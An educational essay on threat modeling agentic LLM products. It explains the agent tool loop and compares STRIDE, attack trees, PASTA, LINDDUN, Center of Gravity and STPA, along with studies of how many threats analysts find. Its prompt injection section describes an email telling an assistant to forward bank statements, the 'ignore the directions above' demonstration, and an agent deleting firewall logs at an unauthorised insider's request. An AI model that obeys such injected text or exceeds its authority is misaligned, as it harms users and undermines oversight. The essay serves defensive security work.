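# Threat Modeling Agentic Products Before Launch

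## What threat modeling is and what an agentic product is

Threat modeling means analyzing a representation of a system, usually a diagram or a written description, to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. The result is a threat model. Teams can start before any code exists, so threat modeling is one form of pre-launch review, the security and safety analysis a team does before users get the product and while it can still change the design. Microsoft employees were writing about threats to their products by 1999, and the company later made threat modeling part of its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory set of development practices.

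Agentic products are much newer. An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools to reach a goal. An agentic product is one whose users rely on one or more of these agents to act for them, such as by refunding an order or fixing a bug. The company doesn't specify the agent's exact steps in advance, which complicates threat modeling because it starts from a description of what the system does.

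### The four questions

Threat modeling has many methods (STRIDE is probably the best known), but most are based on four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack worked out between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, lists nearly the same questions.

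The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams often answer with a data flow diagram, which shows external parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. The diagram helps them find the trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts to different degrees. For example, there is a trust boundary between a customer's browser and a shop's server. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team asked what it is building may go back over everything it has ever made, including the parts that are now hard to change.

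The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack keeps it vague on purpose, so that people who have never heard of STRIDE can answer it and to avoid arguments about what counts as a threat.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" in four ways: it can mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. In one of Shostack's examples, a sign-up process collects pictures of customers' identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again but has to protect them, so it may do better not to collect them. Shostack doesn't count fixing the issues as threat modeling, which may be over once they are on the team's to-do list. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that a team can complete a threat model without fixing anything.

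The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Threat Modeling Manifesto softens to "a good enough job". It began as a fairly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found some threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. Shostack has since added longer-term signs of success, such as fewer or milder findings in incident reports and in penetration tests, where a company has specialists attack its own system.

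### Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents

The code behind an online shop's search box might paste whatever a visitor types straight into a command written in the database language SQL. The threat is that someone types database commands instead of a product name and reads every customer's address. Security people call this attack SQL injection.

The vulnerability is the pasting of text into the database command. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The word "trigger" matters because NIST's *threat source* entry covers accidents as well as attacks. A customer called O'Brien, whose apostrophe breaks the database command, can trigger the same weakness without meaning any harm.

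A mitigation is a design change or control that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. The usual one here is a parameterised query, which keeps the typed text separate from the command so the database can never run it. Some risk remains, because a programmer may forget the technique on one page, or an employee with a valid password may copy the addresses. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines the term as the portion of risk that remains after security measures, and somebody at the shop has to accept that risk.

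An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks its limits, such as when someone downloads the addresses. The shop could have the vulnerability for ten years without an incident, so the number of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of the number of harms.

### How an LLM agent works

*I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison, a software writer, settled on this definition after collecting 211 from other people. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that wraps around the model and runs the loop.

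Suppose an email assistant has tools to search a mailbox, open a message and send one. Its user asks it to find the plumber's invoice and send it to an accountant. The sequence below follows Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's guide for developers:

1. The harness sends the model the user's message, along with the developer's instructions and a list of the tools. All of this text is the model's context.
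2. The model processes the context and emits a tool call, a structured request that software run an action. Here it names the search tool and supplies "plumber invoice" as the argument.
3. The harness runs the search. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model emits another tool call, perhaps to open a message and then to send it on. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

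Two details matter for security. At step 4, the earlier messages go back to the model along with the new result, so an email the agent opened early on can still influence a tool call several rounds later. Between steps 2 and 3, ordinary code can inspect a request and refuse it, but the developer doesn't always have that opportunity. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the developer's software receives anything.

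The harm a loop like this can do depends on its tools. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, gives examples ranging from looking up the weather to retrieving a user's account details and issuing refunds for lost orders.

### How a stranger's text can steer an action

Now suppose one of the emails in the search results comes from a stranger and tells the assistant to forward the user's bank statements to another address. This instruction enters the context at step 4, in the same stream of text as the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, the next tool call is a well-formed request to send a message, and the harness runs it.

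Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to instruct it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) introduced the name and reported a harmless demonstration by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to ignore the directions above and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase.

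*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that injected text can change which tool an agent's model selects, the arguments it supplies and how it interprets earlier results. The paper distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the system, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in a webpage, document or email that the agent processes for a legitimate reason. An indirect attacker doesn't need any access to the product.

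Authority is the important part of the definition. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) argues that a webpage author's right to decide what the page contains does not include a right to redefine the user's task. The same problem can arise with people inside a company. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider doesn't belong to the IT group that holds such privileges.

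David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a fix equivalent to the parameterised query. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark outside content as data, and both make attacks harder, but neither creates a real boundary between instructions and data. He advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk and using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the product may be a bad use of a language model.

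### Emergent tool use

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Emergent tool use is when an agent composes a sequence of tool calls at run time that no designer specified. This is mostly good, since it is why people want agents, but it makes the second question much harder to answer. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. With 20 tools there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls, not counting the different arguments each call could take. Most of those sequences are pointless, but a review team can't check them one by one.

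Tools that look safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can open private email and send messages can leak the mailbox. Shostack's advice to look at the part you are working on right now fits badly here. He mentions colleagues who fear missing threats that show up only in the whole system, but replies that the wider the view, the smaller the share of the analysis a team can act on. He may well be right about ordinary software, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in their guidance that component-level analysis is insufficient for agents, because risks often come from interactions between parts.

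The guidance also warns that agents may chain tools in unanticipated sequences, which makes it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. It still recommends threat modeling when planning a deployment, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, repeated that recommendation in its notice announcing the guidance. The two positions are compatible if reviewers can limit what any sequence can do, even when they can't predict the sequence.

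### Reviewing before launch or learning from incidents

The alternative to early review is to launch, wait for something to go wrong and then fix it. This works eventually. David C recounts that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

Learning this way mostly harmed people who had no say in the design. A pre-launch review takes staff time and may delay the launch, while a breach harms both the company and the customers whose data leaks. The National Cyber Security Centre warns in a press release that prompt injection could lead to worse breaches than SQL injection did, affecting British businesses and citizens into the next decade (ADS Group, *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*).

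Shostack argues that early review saves the company money too. Changing a finished interface forces changes in everything that connects to it, and a team that discovers a risk late has fewer options and more arguments about priorities. This is plausible, but he supports it with an analogy to pouring concrete in the wrong place and gives no figures. He also has a financial interest in the claim because he sells threat modeling training.

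The two approaches also produce different knowledge. Reviewers can consider an attack that nobody has tried yet, but they can't be sure that anyone will. Because they work from a design, they can also miss vulnerabilities that arise later. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, notes that this can happen as late as deployment. An incident proves that a path to harm exists in the running product, but it doesn't reveal the paths nobody has taken. The company also has to notice the incident, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who works through a trusted agent can leave audit logs that look legitimate.

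Ideally, incident responders would help with the reviews. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Two said incident responders were particularly useful because they know which weaknesses attackers actually use. The responders rarely attended because they didn't have time.

### From a review to a prevented incident

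For an early review to prevent an incident, four things have to happen. The cause must be visible in the design, the analyst must find it, the team must fix it, and the fix must hold. Among the incidents that would have happened without any review, the share that review prevents is therefore a product:

P(prevented) = P(visible) × P(found, if visible) × P(fixed, if found) × P(holds, if fixed)

If each of the four links succeeds 80% of the time, an invented figure, review prevents only about 41% of the incidents. A weak link also limits the value of improving the others. If the figures are instead 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, review prevents 16% of incidents, and training that raises the analyst's figure from 50% to 75% increases that only to 24%.

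Each kind of evidence tests only some of these links. In a controlled experiment, researchers give analysts a description of a system and score the threats the analysts report. The usual scores are precision, the share of reported threats that are valid, and recall, the share of valid threats that the analysts reported. Such an experiment measures how well analysts find threats, but doesn't show whether a real team would have fixed any of them.

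Interviews are a better way to learn whether teams fix the threats they identify. The organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied mostly handled follow-up ad hoc, usually leaving it to the development team, and penetration tests tended to find issues that teams had never resolved. This suggests that fixing threats is a weak point in the process, though a sample of 13 people is too small to measure how weak.

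Attack tests on a working agent show whether a fix holds against the attacks the testers try that day. Fixes can also become less effective over time. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually start to rely on its outputs, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits all of the purchasing agent's access.

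Comparing past incidents with the original designs tests whether the causes were visible at the time, although a cause is much easier to see once you know what happened. Field records of vulnerabilities or incidents from before and after a company adopts review come closest to testing the whole process. But companies rarely change only one thing at a time, so the effect of review is hard to isolate, and you can't tell from a disappointing result which step failed.

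According to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), surveys, threat models and practitioner frameworks may name threats that nobody has systematically tested against a working agent. A long threat model for an agentic product may therefore show that the analysts were thorough, but not how many of the threats it lists could really happen.

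## How the main threat-modeling methods work

"What can go wrong?" is hard to answer without a starting point, so threat-modeling methods give a team a narrower task, such as going through a diagram part by part or working backwards from an attacker's goal. The methods differ in what the team needs before it can start and in what it will probably overlook.

A support-ticket service with no AI makes a convenient test case. Customers of an online shop write in about their orders, and support workers read the messages and reply. A web application relays the messages and stores them in a database.

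### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, as Shostack recounts in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*. STRIDE is an acronym for six threat categories, and much of the method consists of deciding where to look for each category. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen divide the method into four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*.

The team first draws a data flow diagram and lists its security assumptions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends writing down what the system is for, who uses it and what data it holds. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, gives the usual symbols: rectangles for external parties, circles for processes, parallel lines for data stores, arrows for flows and dotted lines for trust boundaries.

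The ticket service has two external parties (the customer and the support worker), one process (the application) and one data store (the ticket database). The application exchanges data with each of the other three. Each arrow points only one way, so there are six flows. The customer and the worker are outside the trust boundary, and the application and the database are inside it.

Hernan and colleagues offer some rules for spotting a bad diagram. In their example, a company collects sales figures in a database, but the first diagram shows nobody reading them. Whoever reads the figures could also leak them, so the reader belongs in the diagram even if a designer might call them out of scope. The improved diagram shows the salespeople's computers only as external parties, because an attacker doesn't have to use the company's software. Similarly, in the ticket service, an attacker can skip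 a message-length check that runs in the customer's browser.

The team might assume that all connections use encryption and that every support worker has a separate account. It later discards any threat that an assumption rules out, so if the assumption is wrong, the team has discarded a real threat.

The second step is to map the parts of the diagram to the six categories:

- Spoofing is impersonating another user or program, such as when a stranger logs in as a support worker.
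- Tampering is changing something without permission, such as the order number in a stored ticket.
- Repudiation is being able to deny an action. A worker might delete a complaint and then say that somebody else did it.
- Information disclosure is obtaining private information, such as another customer's address.
- Denial of service is making the system unavailable to the people it is for, perhaps by flooding it with junk tickets.
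- Elevation of privilege is gaining access that the system normally protects. A customer who reaches the staff pages has done this.

Some categories don't apply to some kinds of element. The mapping in Scandariato and colleagues' paper gives these totals for the ticket service:

| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | Categories per element | Elements | Pairs to examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
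| External party | X | | X | | | | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Data store | | X | | X | X | | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | | | | | | | | 10 | 31 |

Without the mapping, the team would have to examine all six categories for each of the ten elements, or 60 pairs. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* describes early meetings at the company that did something like this, asking for the spoofing threat, the tampering threat and so on for every component, and says it didn't work well. The post also explains some of the gaps in the table. For example, a data store only holds data, so it has no privileges to elevate. The table has one exception. If the ticket database also holds the log of who did what, an attacker may attack the log to deny an action, so repudiation applies too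 and the total rises to 32 pairs.

In the third step, the team looks for concrete threats behind each pair, using threat trees as checklists. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides 15 of them for STRIDE. The tree for spoofing a client has branches for stealing existing credentials, abusing the backup login, faking the login page and exploiting weak authentication, each with more specific attacks below it. For the support worker, the team might pick out phishing, an unchanged default password and a password reset that depends on an easily guessed answer. It would drop the branch about copying passwords in transit, because it has assumed encryption.

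Each of Shostack's threat trees ends in a node labelled "other", which he jokes makes the trees technically complete. In practice he focused on the likelier threats, and he admits that the field knows relatively little about which threats actually occur.

The last step is to document the threats. STRIDE doesn't require a particular format. Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which describe an attack the way a use case describes normal use and include a section on how to prevent or detect it. A misuse case for the ticket service might describe an attacker who sends a worker a link to a fake login page, collects the password and reads customers' addresses. The prevention section would list a second login check, which could then become a design requirement.

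Each of the 31 pairs is only a prompt that may produce several threats or none, and the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study still overlooked many threats. Some of the omissions are systematic. STRIDE mostly describes what an attacker does, so it is easy to miss an accident in which everyone means well. Examining one element at a time also hides problems that arise from a combination of elements. Hernan and colleagues concede that threats often appear only when systems are connected, and that they can't show that components which each resist spoofing will resist it together. Shostack's trees stop at first-order threats, so they cover how someone might get administrator access but not everything that person could then do with it.

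STRIDE relies heavily on the diagram staying accurate. The Microsoft post says that the threats against a given design are "static", which is reasonable as long as the design doesn't change. If the shop later lets customers attach photographs, and the team adds a store for them with one flow in and one flow out, there are nine new pairs to examine, and nothing in the old threat model will show that they are missing.

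### Attack trees

A STRIDE analysis can leave a team with a long list of threats and little idea of how they relate to each other. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts that goal at the root and breaks it down into the ways of achieving it. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR node but all of the branches under an AND node.

If the team estimates what each basic step would cost an attacker, it can calculate the cost of the goal:

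cost(OR node) = the cost of its cheapest child

cost(AND node) = the sum of the costs of its children

Here is a small tree for the ticket service, with invented figures:

- Read another customer's tickets (OR): $3,000
  - Bribe a support worker: $10,000
  - Log in as a support worker (AND): $500 + $2,500 = $3,000
    - Obtain the worker's password: $500
    - Get past the second login check: $2,500
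  - Find and exploit a flaw in the application: $5,000

The cheapest attack is to log in as a worker. Suppose the shop gives its workers physical security keys, which raise the cost of getting past the second check to $20,000. The total cost of that branch rises from $3,000 to $20,500. But the minimum cost of reaching the goal rises by only $2,000, to $5,000, because the attacker will look for a flaw in the application instead.

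Schneier's example is a safe. If its owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000 instead of $20,000, the cost of the cheapest attack without special equipment rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten that person instead. He makes a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued about whether its keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, but an attacker could much more easily record what the victim typed.

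Besides cost, a team can mark which steps in a tree are possible, legal or likely to succeed, and then look for the cheapest attack that meets some condition. The right condition depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery, but organised criminals may be willing to go to jail. The cost estimates also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that its estimates assume an attacker who hires other people, and that hours might be a better measure for one skilled enough to work alone.

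The main weakness is that the tree includes only the attacks somebody thought of. An OR node takes the lowest value, so adding a forgotten alternative can lower the cost of the goal but never raise it. Even if every estimate in the ticket tree is right, $3,000 is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. Schneier suggests handing the tree to someone else to add to, repeatedly and perhaps over several months, but few product teams could fit that in before a launch.

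An attack tree describes the routes through a system at one moment. Schneier expects the values to change as attacks get easier, and a team can recalculate the tree after a modification. Recalculating works well when a change affects the values of a known step, but less well when the change opens a new route, because someone has to notice the route first. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, suggests that teams can use trees to find threats, or to organise threats they found in some other way.

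### PASTA

Neither STRIDE nor an attack tree tells a team how much the shop would lose from an attack. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, begins with that question. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana created the method and published a book on it in 2015. UcedaVélez runs the security firm VerSprite, whose description of the seven stages would apply to the ticket service roughly like this:

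1. Define the objectives. The shop might decide that leaking customers' addresses would be much worse than an hour without support.
2. Define the technical scope by listing the software and infrastructure that the service depends on, including the parts the shop didn't write.
3. Decompose the application into data flows, assets, trust boundaries and access controls.
4. Analyze the threats, using reports of real attacks on similar services.
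5. Look for weaknesses in the design and the code, and check which of the threats they support.
6. Model the attacks with attack trees, and emulate them to see which ones would work.
7. Estimate the business risk of the threats that survive, and choose countermeasures by impact, likelihood and cost.

PASTA takes much of its content from other sources. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* describes the method as a way to connect other frameworks. The fourth stage uses MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, and the fifth uses public records of known vulnerabilities. VerSprite also suggests using STRIDE to list threats during the fourth stage.

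PASTA's main attraction is its reliance on evidence, but this also limits which threats it finds. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) notes that working from known threats won't reveal those that arise from a system's unique design, although analysts can also look for those. VerSprite, which sells PASTA reviews, says the method addresses real risk rather than theoretical issues. That distinction is less helpful for a new kind of product, where a threat may be theoretical only because nobody has had the chance to attempt the attack.

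PASTA also needs an implementation to examine. According to the Wisconsin chapter, the fifth stage does this through code analysis, penetration testing and databases of known vulnerabilities. A team with only a diagram can do the first four stages but needs code to continue. *Diving Deeper into PASTA*, a chapter of the 2015 book, recommends running the stages in parallel with development. That seems sensible, but the emulated attacks, which are the most convincing part of the method, then come when the design is already harder to change. They also test only one version of the code, so a later version may need the last three stages again.

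### LINDDUN

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats. The ticket service could resist every attacker and still violate its customers' privacy, for instance by keeping their complaints forever. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed LINDDUN, and The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* calls it by far the most widely known method of its kind. Its steps are much the same as STRIDE's, but it sorts threats into seven categories.

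*Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* (Sion, Wuyts and colleagues) defines these privacy threats. Linking is connecting two pieces of data, even without knowing whose they are, such as two complaints sent under different names from the same device. Identifying is working out who the person is. Detecting is learning that some data exists, even without being able to read it. For example, if an online shop's login page reveals whether an email address has an account, anyone can check whether the owner of that address shops there. Data disclosure is learning the content of the data. Unawareness means that customers don't know what the shop does with their data, and non-compliance means that the shop breaks the law or its own policy.

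The remaining LINDDUN category, non-repudiation, covers cases where someone can't deny having done something. For example, a customer who reports a seller for harassment may not want a permanent record that proves who complained. This is the reverse of STRIDE's repudiation threat, where the shop worries that someone can deny an action, and a detailed log is the natural mitigation. A team that uses both methods will sometimes have to choose which threat to address, without guidance from either method.

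LINDDUN's mapping has three categories for each external party and six for each process, data store and data flow. The ticket service therefore has 6 + 6 + 6 + 36 = 54 pairs to examine, compared with 31 for STRIDE. Some of this effort is wasted. Sion and colleagues give the example of a database that never responds to requests. It can't reveal whether a record exists, but an analyst following the mapping would still look for a detection threat.

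The element-by-element approach also misses threats. Sion and colleagues describe a database that returns too much information, which may identify the people in the records. The queries may also identify the person making them, but an analyst who considers the database only once could easily stop after finding the first problem. Sion and colleagues propose analyzing interactions instead, each made up of a source, a flow and a destination. The ticket service has six interactions and ten elements, so the analyst would switch context less often. There may not be fewer threats to review, however, because they cite reports that the interaction approach produces more.

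A threat model depends heavily on the analyst's judgement about context. NIST's *Question 2* applies LINDDUN to a workflow for genomic data. For the stage where a sample goes to a technician, it keeps only the linking category, because sending the sample to someone known to work on one disease would connect it to that disease. It gives a short reason for dismissing each of the other categories, such as the person having given informed consent. Writing these reasons down is good practice because someone can check whether they still hold when the workflow changes.

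LINDDUN isn't meant to find every security problem, and it has no category for some attacks, such as flooding the ticket service with junk. A LINDDUN analysis also assumes that both the diagram and the uses of the data stay the same. If the marketing department starts reading support tickets to decide whom to advertise to, customers face a new privacy threat, even if every process, store and flow is unchanged.

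### Center of Gravity

STRIDE and LINDDUN examine every element of the system diagram, however little depends on it. The Center of Gravity method, which began as a nineteenth-century military idea, is meant to identify the one asset that everything else depends on. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught it to staff at New York City's cyber defence agency, and their paper, *The Battle for New York*, describes it as a chain of questions.

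The team starts with the objective, which for the ticket service might be that customers get help without strangers reading their messages. It lists the assets that support the objective and picks out the pivotal one, called the center of gravity, which here is probably the application. The team then identifies the application's critical capabilities, which are the things it does that the objective depends on, such as showing each worker the right tickets. Critical requirements are what the application uses to do those things, such as the login system. A critical vulnerability is a condition in which a requirement deteriorates so far that the center of gravity stops working as intended. For example, the login system might go down or accept a stolen password.

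For each vulnerability, the team then asks what threats could exploit it and what they would require. A phisher, for example, would need the workers' email addresses and a convincing fake page. Finally, the team writes a defence plan that removes vulnerabilities or makes the attacker's requirements harder to meet, such as by introducing security keys. The method covers a broader range of threats than STRIDE because it can include accidents and poorly trained users as well as attackers.

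The obvious risk is choosing the wrong center. In New York, 16 of 18 technicians chose a digital security tool, while four of six people in support roles chose something like funding, policies or relationships. Each answer may be fair for the person who gave it, but a product team's threat model would depend on whom it invited. The method can also understate harms that leave the organisation running. If one customer's address leaks, the application still works, so the leak may not be listed as a critical vulnerability unless the team included privacy in the objective.

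The chain assumes that the team can list its assets and that one of them remains central. One participant in New York objected that this is difficult with cloud services, where part of what you depend on is in someone else's infrastructure and you don't know where.

### STPA

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to argue that accidents can come from interactions between components that all meet their requirements. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to signal touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. No part of the spacecraft broke, so a search for broken parts would not have found the problem, and neither would a search for attackers.

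System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method from safety engineering, where analysts have applied it to aircraft, cars and power plants. Suppose the ticket application automatically closes any ticket after seven days without a reply from the customer.

The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which system states could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas call such a state a hazard if it would cause a loss in the worst-case environment. For example, if a customer writes in about an overheating kettle, the loss might be a burn, and the hazard is that an unresolved safety complaint is no longer in the queue.

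The second step is to draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The application is a controller, "close ticket" is one of its commands (or control actions), and the customer's replies are feedback. Each controller has a process model, its internal picture of the situation. The application's process model is just a field recording when the customer last replied.

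Third, the analyst looks for contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. There are four ways this can happen:

- The controller doesn't give the command. If the application never closes finished tickets, urgent ones may get lost among them.
- The controller gives the command when it shouldn't, such as by closing the kettle ticket while the kettle is still overheating.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The application might close the ticket before the worker's safety advice has gone out.
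- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. This doesn't apply here, because closing a ticket is a single event, but it would apply to something continuous like braking.

The unsafe control action for the lander in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) is the computer disabling the thruster while the spacecraft is in the air.

Finally, the analyst works backwards to explain how the unsafe action could happen. The customer may have replied from a different email address, so the application couldn't match the message to the ticket and didn't update the last-reply field. Seven days later, the application closed the ticket as designed. Possible solutions are to send unmatched replies to a worker or to never close safety complaints automatically.

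To cover security as well, Leveson and Thomas also ask in the last step how an adversary could cause the same thing. For example, a dishonest seller who could intercept the customer's replies could get the ticket closed without touching the application. The team has already worked out which commands are dangerous, so including attackers takes little extra work. STPA also allows a team to list the loss of sensitive information, but someone who copies the ticket database may not disturb any command or feedback, so I expect STRIDE or LINDDUN to find this kind of leak more readily.

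According to the handbook, the control structure also usually omits purely physical relationships, such as a fire spreading between two parts that are close together. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so it keeps an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. This guards against wishful thinking, but it gives a team little help in deciding which of two equally serious scenarios is more likely.

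Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional hazard analyses, STPA found all the scenarios the others did and many more, and took less time and money. They are promoting their own method. The comparisons were also with techniques for finding failures, such as fault trees, so they don't show that STPA is better than STRIDE at finding attacks.

STPA can work from a less complete design than the other methods. An analyst can begin with one controller, one control action and one thing it controls, and Leveson and Thomas consider it most efficient to start before the design details are settled. The analysis also doesn't assume that commands arrive in the expected order or that anyone obeys them. It does require a list of the commands each controller can give, and any command added later needs its own analysis.

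### The methods side by side

The methods are easy to combine. A team with little time might reasonably use STRIDE for the whole diagram and STPA for the few commands that could do serious harm. A team can start any of them before the product is finished, but each method depends on someone first listing data flows, routes of attack or commands.

| Method | What the team starts with | What it tends to miss | What it assumes about the design |
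|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A data flow diagram and security assumptions | Accidents, and threats that arise from combinations of parts | The diagram stays accurate, so the threats stay the same |
| Attack trees | An attacker's goal and estimates for each step | Any route that nobody thinks of | The routes are known, though their costs can change |
| PASTA | Business objectives, technical scope, reports of real attacks and, later, code | Threats unique to the design, unless analysts look for them separately | The version under test resembles the one that users get |
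| LINDDUN | A data flow diagram and knowledge of how the company uses personal data | Security threats that don't affect privacy | Both the diagram and the uses of the data stay the same |
| Center of Gravity | An objective and a list of assets | Harms that leave the central asset working | One asset stays pivotal, and the team knows what it depends on |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and at least one control loop | Purely physical interactions, and probably quiet data leaks | The list of commands is current, but their order can vary |

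## Controlled experiments on how many threats analysts find

Controlled experiments can measure how many threats a method misses, but they need a reference answer to score teams against. Nobody has a complete list of the threats to a real system, so the reference answer always involves some judgement, and the scores depend heavily on how the researchers wrote it.

### Students analyzing a newspaper's software

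Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 students in the last year of a computer science master's degree to analyze a digital publishing system with STRIDE. Journalists use the system to produce a newspaper's online edition, subscribers read it and advertisers place ads in it. The students worked in teams, mostly of four, as part of a course. They had about 50 pages of documentation and roughly ten days to hand in a report. In the first two years the system had no security controls. In the third year the students added controls over who could log in and what each user could do before they analyzed the system.

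| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Average size of diagram | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Valid threats per hour, before documentation | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The students were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed nearly two-thirds of the ones they could have reported. Most teams did worse than the average. In the first two years, one team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. The median team's recall was only about 0.26. Students overlooked almost three denial-of-service threats for each one they found, the worst ratio of any category. Repudiation had the highest error rate, with about as many incorrect threats reported as correct ones.

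These results depend on what counts as an overlooked threat. Two of the researchers decided which of the attacks at the ends of the branches in STRIDE's threat trees applied to the system. They counted an attack as overlooked if a team's report contained no example of it. A team that described eavesdropping on one data flow didn't have to repeat it for the others. If the researchers had required every threat for every element, the average team would have had to find 214 threats, and its 21 valid ones would have been about a tenth of the total.

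This way of counting is lenient but narrow. A threat was valid only if it matched something in the trees, so a team that thought of a new attack would have received no credit for it and might have lost precision. Every attack in the trees also had the same weight, whether or not a real attacker would try it.

Teams that spent longer on the task didn't find more valid threats. Scandariato and colleagues don't settle why, but the rule about repeats may be part of the reason. Once a team has described eavesdropping, spending another three hours describing it for the remaining data flows adds nothing to its score. The team has to think of a different kind of attack, and extra time may not help much with that. Some teams may also have been slow because they were struggling. There were only ten teams and they set their own hours, so the study can't rule out that extra time would have helped any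 one of them.

Teams that found the search more difficult identified more valid threats, with a correlation of 0.81. Perhaps the teams that found it easy hadn't noticed how many threats they were missing.

Precision and recall changed little in the third year, which Scandariato and colleagues take as a sign that the results also hold for systems with some security built in. Productivity fell by what looks like a large amount, but the difference wasn't statistically significant with only four teams. The diagrams were also three times as big and only one researcher marked the reports, so it's hard to tell how much the new controls contributed to the fall.

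The participants were students, not security engineers, so the results may not apply to professionals. Scandariato and colleagues reply that students suit a first exploratory study and have done about as well as professionals at some tasks, such as selecting requirements and estimating lead times. These students also had more training than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners got two hours at most. But estimating lead times requires no knowledge of attackers, so students' performance at it may not predict how well they find threats.

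Some evidence also suggests that experience changes what people find. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) cites earlier studies in which experts covered the threat categories fairly evenly, while non-experts reported many tampering, denial of service and information disclosure threats. I would treat the recall of 0.36 as a figure for well-trained beginners.

### Elements or interactions

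Teams that miss this many threats might find more by examining the diagram differently. The students in the newspaper study examined one element at a time. In another variant of STRIDE, analysts examine interactions between elements, much as Sion and colleagues proposed for LINDDUN.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested both variants on 110 master's students. The system was a home monitoring service that alerts the owner to events such as smoke. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students and give the averages for both:

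| | Original, by element | Original, by interaction | Replication, by element | Replication, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Invalid threats per team | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

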